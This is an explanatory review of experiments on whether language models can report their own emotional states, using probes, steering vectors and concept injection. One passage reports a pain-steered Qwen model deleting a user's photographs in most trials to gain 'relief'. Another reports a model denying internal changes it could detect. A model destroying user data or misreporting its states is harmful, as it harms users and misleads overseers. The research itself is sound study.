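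Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a model about its feelings disturbs its internal state. At the start of the answer, the probe reading was typically three standard deviations from what it would have been at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the change may have less to do with being asked about feelings than with having to write a single digit. This fits Anthropic's finding that emotion representations in Claude mostly reflect the next few words. If a model has no lasting state of happiness, asking about its happiness after a reply can measure little.

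However, probe readings at the start of two consecutive replies typically had a correlation of 0.50 when no question came between the replies. The rating hardly followed the part of the reading that persisted, either.

To test whether the states affect the ratings, Martorell and Bianchi added each probe's direction to the activations or subtracted it, keeping the conversation the same. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between adding and subtracting was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. By Lindsey's definition, the ratings are therefore partly grounded.

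The ratings aren't specific, though. If a happiness rating measures happiness, it should follow the happiness probe more closely than the other three. A rating followed its own probe most closely in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance would give 8. On average, ratings did favour their own probes slightly more than chance would predict. But a model's answer about happiness may largely reflect some other state, just as a tired person may say she is sad.

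### An earlier version with the opposite result

A version of the same paper from March 2026 was much more optimistic. It used 40 conversations and mainly studied one model, Llama 3.2 3B. In the Llama models, the ratings agreed better with the probes as the models got larger:

| State | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Interest | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Focus | −0.08 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
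| Impulsivity | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The numbers are correlations between the ratings and the probe readings. Only wellbeing and interest improved steadily, but after leaving out two cases in which steering had moved the rating the wrong way, the researchers concluded that the ability could grow with size. In the current version, the ratings' match with the state before the question doesn't improve with size in either the Llama or the Gemma family.

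Part of the difference probably comes from the adjustment for trends. The earlier correlations combined all the turns, and in the Llama models both the wellbeing rating and the wellbeing probe's reading rose over a conversation. Two things that rise together will correlate even if neither depends on the other. The current version removes such trends, uses more models and conversations, and compares readings from before and after the question, so its results deserve more weight. But the reversal shows how much the result depends on choices about probes and statistics.

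### Pain that models carry but don't report

Ferrara ran the experiment closest to Jane's interview. He added a vector for pain, sadness or fear while a model read one of 120 neutral tasks and wrote its answer. The pain vector was the one Tagliabue and colleagues had used to change models' behaviour. He then asked the model in a new message whether anything had changed. It could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

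Ferrara used three comparisons to interpret the answers. In *sham* trials, he added no vector. In other trials, he added random vectors that disrupted the model's output about as much as the pain vector did. In *text-only* trials, he removed the vector and showed the model the answer it had written under it. If the model does no better with the vector than from the text alone, its answers don't show that it has access to its internal state.

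Ferrara varied the wording of the question and the strength of the vector in three model versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving 36 combinations for pain. In 35 of them, the model never named pain. In the other, it named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger model, never named it.

In those trials, Ferrara removed the vector before asking the question, although the model could still draw on the vector's effects on the earlier text. Ferrara therefore also ran trials with the vector left on while the model answered. The table shows how often three of the models identified pain when the vector was at about the strength that had changed behaviour in the original study, and at two and a half times that strength.

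| | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names pain in itself, original strength | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Names pain in itself, higher strength | 37.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Names pain in a neutral passage, higher strength | 38.3% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Unaltered model names pain in the altered answer, higher strength | 24.2% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

At the higher strength, Llama reported pain of its own fairly often, but it found pain just as often in a harmless passage that Ferrara presented as someone else's. The vector was affecting everything Llama wrote, so these answers aren't evidence of self-knowledge. The last row shows that an unaltered model could sometimes recognise pain from the affected answers, though it more often identified the emotion in the two Qwen models' answers as sadness.

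The information was still present when the model began its report. A probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This was expected, because Ferrara had added the difference himself, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. He therefore trained extra weights to report the vectors, using answers whose text was the same in every condition. With these weights, the models named the right state in every trial on new tasks. But when he trained them on some states and tested them on others, they mostly failed. Qwen 7B, for instance, labelled sadness as pain every time. The training seems to have taught the models to recognise particular vectors, but not to tell in general what state they were in.

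The pain vector also changed what the models did. When Qwen 32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain vector, 29% with the sadness vector and none without a vector. However, part of the pain vector's effect was to make the model choose the first option, so these results don't simply show that it acted on pain. In a related test, it could press a button that promised relief but deleted the photographs, or one that did nothing. With the pain vector, it chose deletion in 92% of trials when the harmful button was described first and 16% when it was described second.

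Results were somewhat better for sadness and fear than for pain. With the vector on, models named the emotion in themselves more often than in the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons. For example, Qwen 7B named fear in itself in 37% of trials and in the passage in 7.5%. In two other comparisons, models named sadness less often in themselves than in the passage. These results suggest that some emotional states can influence a report, but not reliably.

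### Reports based on public text

Singh and colleagues, whom Ferrara cites, argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning information that isn't in the input. Otherwise a model could pass by describing itself as it would describe another system that had written the same words. Ruth's first judgement that she was angry would fail the same test.

Martorell and Bianchi's results show why this objection matters. They asked each model to rate how it felt and how the user seemed. Across the four states, these two ratings had an association of 0.27 to 0.38. The model's rating of itself had an only slightly stronger association, 0.31 to 0.44, with a rating of "the assistant", the same system described in the third person. These associations may arise simply because a cheerful conversation raises all the ratings.

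In one of Ferrara's experiments, the transcript described buttons that would relieve the model's pain. After Qwen 7B pressed a harmful button, it named pain more often when it had only the transcript (15% of trials) than when Ferrara added the pain vector again (6%). Without the text-only trials, the 6% could have been mistaken for evidence of introspection.

Lindsey's evidence is harder to dismiss on these grounds. In his successful trials, the model reported a thought before it had written anything it could have inferred the thought from. In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if it were the model's own answer, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he had added a vector for bread to the activations just before the inserted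 word. The transcripts were identical, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations.

This access is limited to whether a word fitted what the model was about to say, but it shows that a model's account of its past can depend on more than the transcript. Martorell and Bianchi also cite Binder and colleagues, who found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. So the objection holds for many self-reports, especially ratings of mood, but not for all of them.

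### Whether the probe measures the state it is named after

When a report and a probe disagree, the error may be in the probe. Ferrara's results raise this doubt about the pain vector. He added the vector while Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:". None of the completions contained words for physical pain, such as "hurt" or "ache". With the vector at its original strength, 9 of 10 contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless".

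The most common answer, that nothing had changed, was false whatever the vector stood for. But if the vector stands for something more like shame, which wasn't on the list, not choosing "pain" wasn't in itself a mistake. Ferrara also let the models describe their state in their own words, and a second model judged the descriptions without knowing which condition they came from. These descriptions didn't reveal pain either.

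Another version of the objection is that the vector represents pain as a topic, regardless of who is in pain. Ferrara found that vectors from first-person ("I") and third-person sentences were similar, but that the pain vector responded about twice as strongly to first-person pain as to third-person pain, each measured against neutral sentences of the same kind. In the later layers, though, it generally responded more to threats against a coworker or the user than to the same threats against the assistant. So the vector carries some information about whose pain it is, but it doesn't specifically represent the assistant's own pain.

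Martorell and Bianchi also tested their probes without using ratings. They steered the models' replies in opposite directions and asked another model which reply was happier, more focused and so on. It chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state. They also told models to reply as happily as possible, for example, and the probe readings almost always rose. These are good signs that the probes measure expressed emotion. But a miserable man can write a cheerful birthday card, and a probe built from cheerful writing would be a poor check on his report that he is miserable. Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure expression, but reply that a rating is still a poor measure if it doesn't even match the tone of the model's last answer.

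### Trained denials and trained claims

Companies train their models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's claim or denial of feeling may reflect that training more than the model's current state. Either report is informative about that state only if it changes when the state does.

Macar and colleagues found that training a model to refuse requests suppresses some correct reports. They removed the activation pattern associated with refusals from Gemma, then asked it again about inserted thoughts.

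| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a thought when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports a thought when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

Correct detection increased far more than false alarms did, so the model had evidently been denying many changes it could detect. It named the concept in about four in ten correct detections both before and after, so it didn't get better at identifying the changes. Further training on answers that affirmed having thoughts also increased correct detection.

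A model without this kind of training would not necessarily report its states accurately. Gemma's *base model*, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant, reported an inserted thought in about 42% of trials whether or not there was one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a thought had been inserted. In the OLMo family of models, reliable detection appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training seems to have made the models answer no by default, without which a yes would be uninformative, but also made them say no too often.

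Removing a model's denials that it has feelings didn't help it report pain. Ferrara added extra weights to Qwen 7B, released by Tagliabue and colleagues, that stop a model from insisting it has no feelings. Under one wording of the question, the model then reported an inserted pattern "with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, compared with none before. But it never named pain, and it gave the same answer just as readily when Ferrara had inserted nothing, so the new training had replaced one standard answer with another.

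Ferrara cites an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues that suggests where a denial might arise. Qwen 2.5 32B answered that no concept had been inserted when one had, yet the researchers could read signs of detection in its middle layers. Those signs faded in the last layers. This result is closer to a correct judgement that doesn't reach the answer than to a failure to detect the concept. Ferrara found no equivalent for pain. The probe could still read the condition in the last layer, but in Llama the answer "pain" had become no more likely than in a sham trial.

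### Comparisons with alexithymia

Neither Ferrara nor Martorell and Bianchi compare their models with people with alexithymia, and this research doesn't seem to include an explicit argument for the comparison. Ferrara's results would be the obvious starting point for one, since the models can recognise pain, sadness and fear in a text, but their self-reports often show no sign of a state that changes their behaviour.

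Pain is a poor example for this comparison because people with alexithymia usually have less trouble identifying pain than emotions. Ferrara's models showed the opposite pattern, with fear and sadness sometimes influencing their reports and pain almost never doing so. The models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments are more like someone who knows that she feels something but can't say what. However, the concepts inserted in those experiments were mostly ordinary words, so a model that guessed "apple" after detecting "bread" was not misidentifying an emotion.
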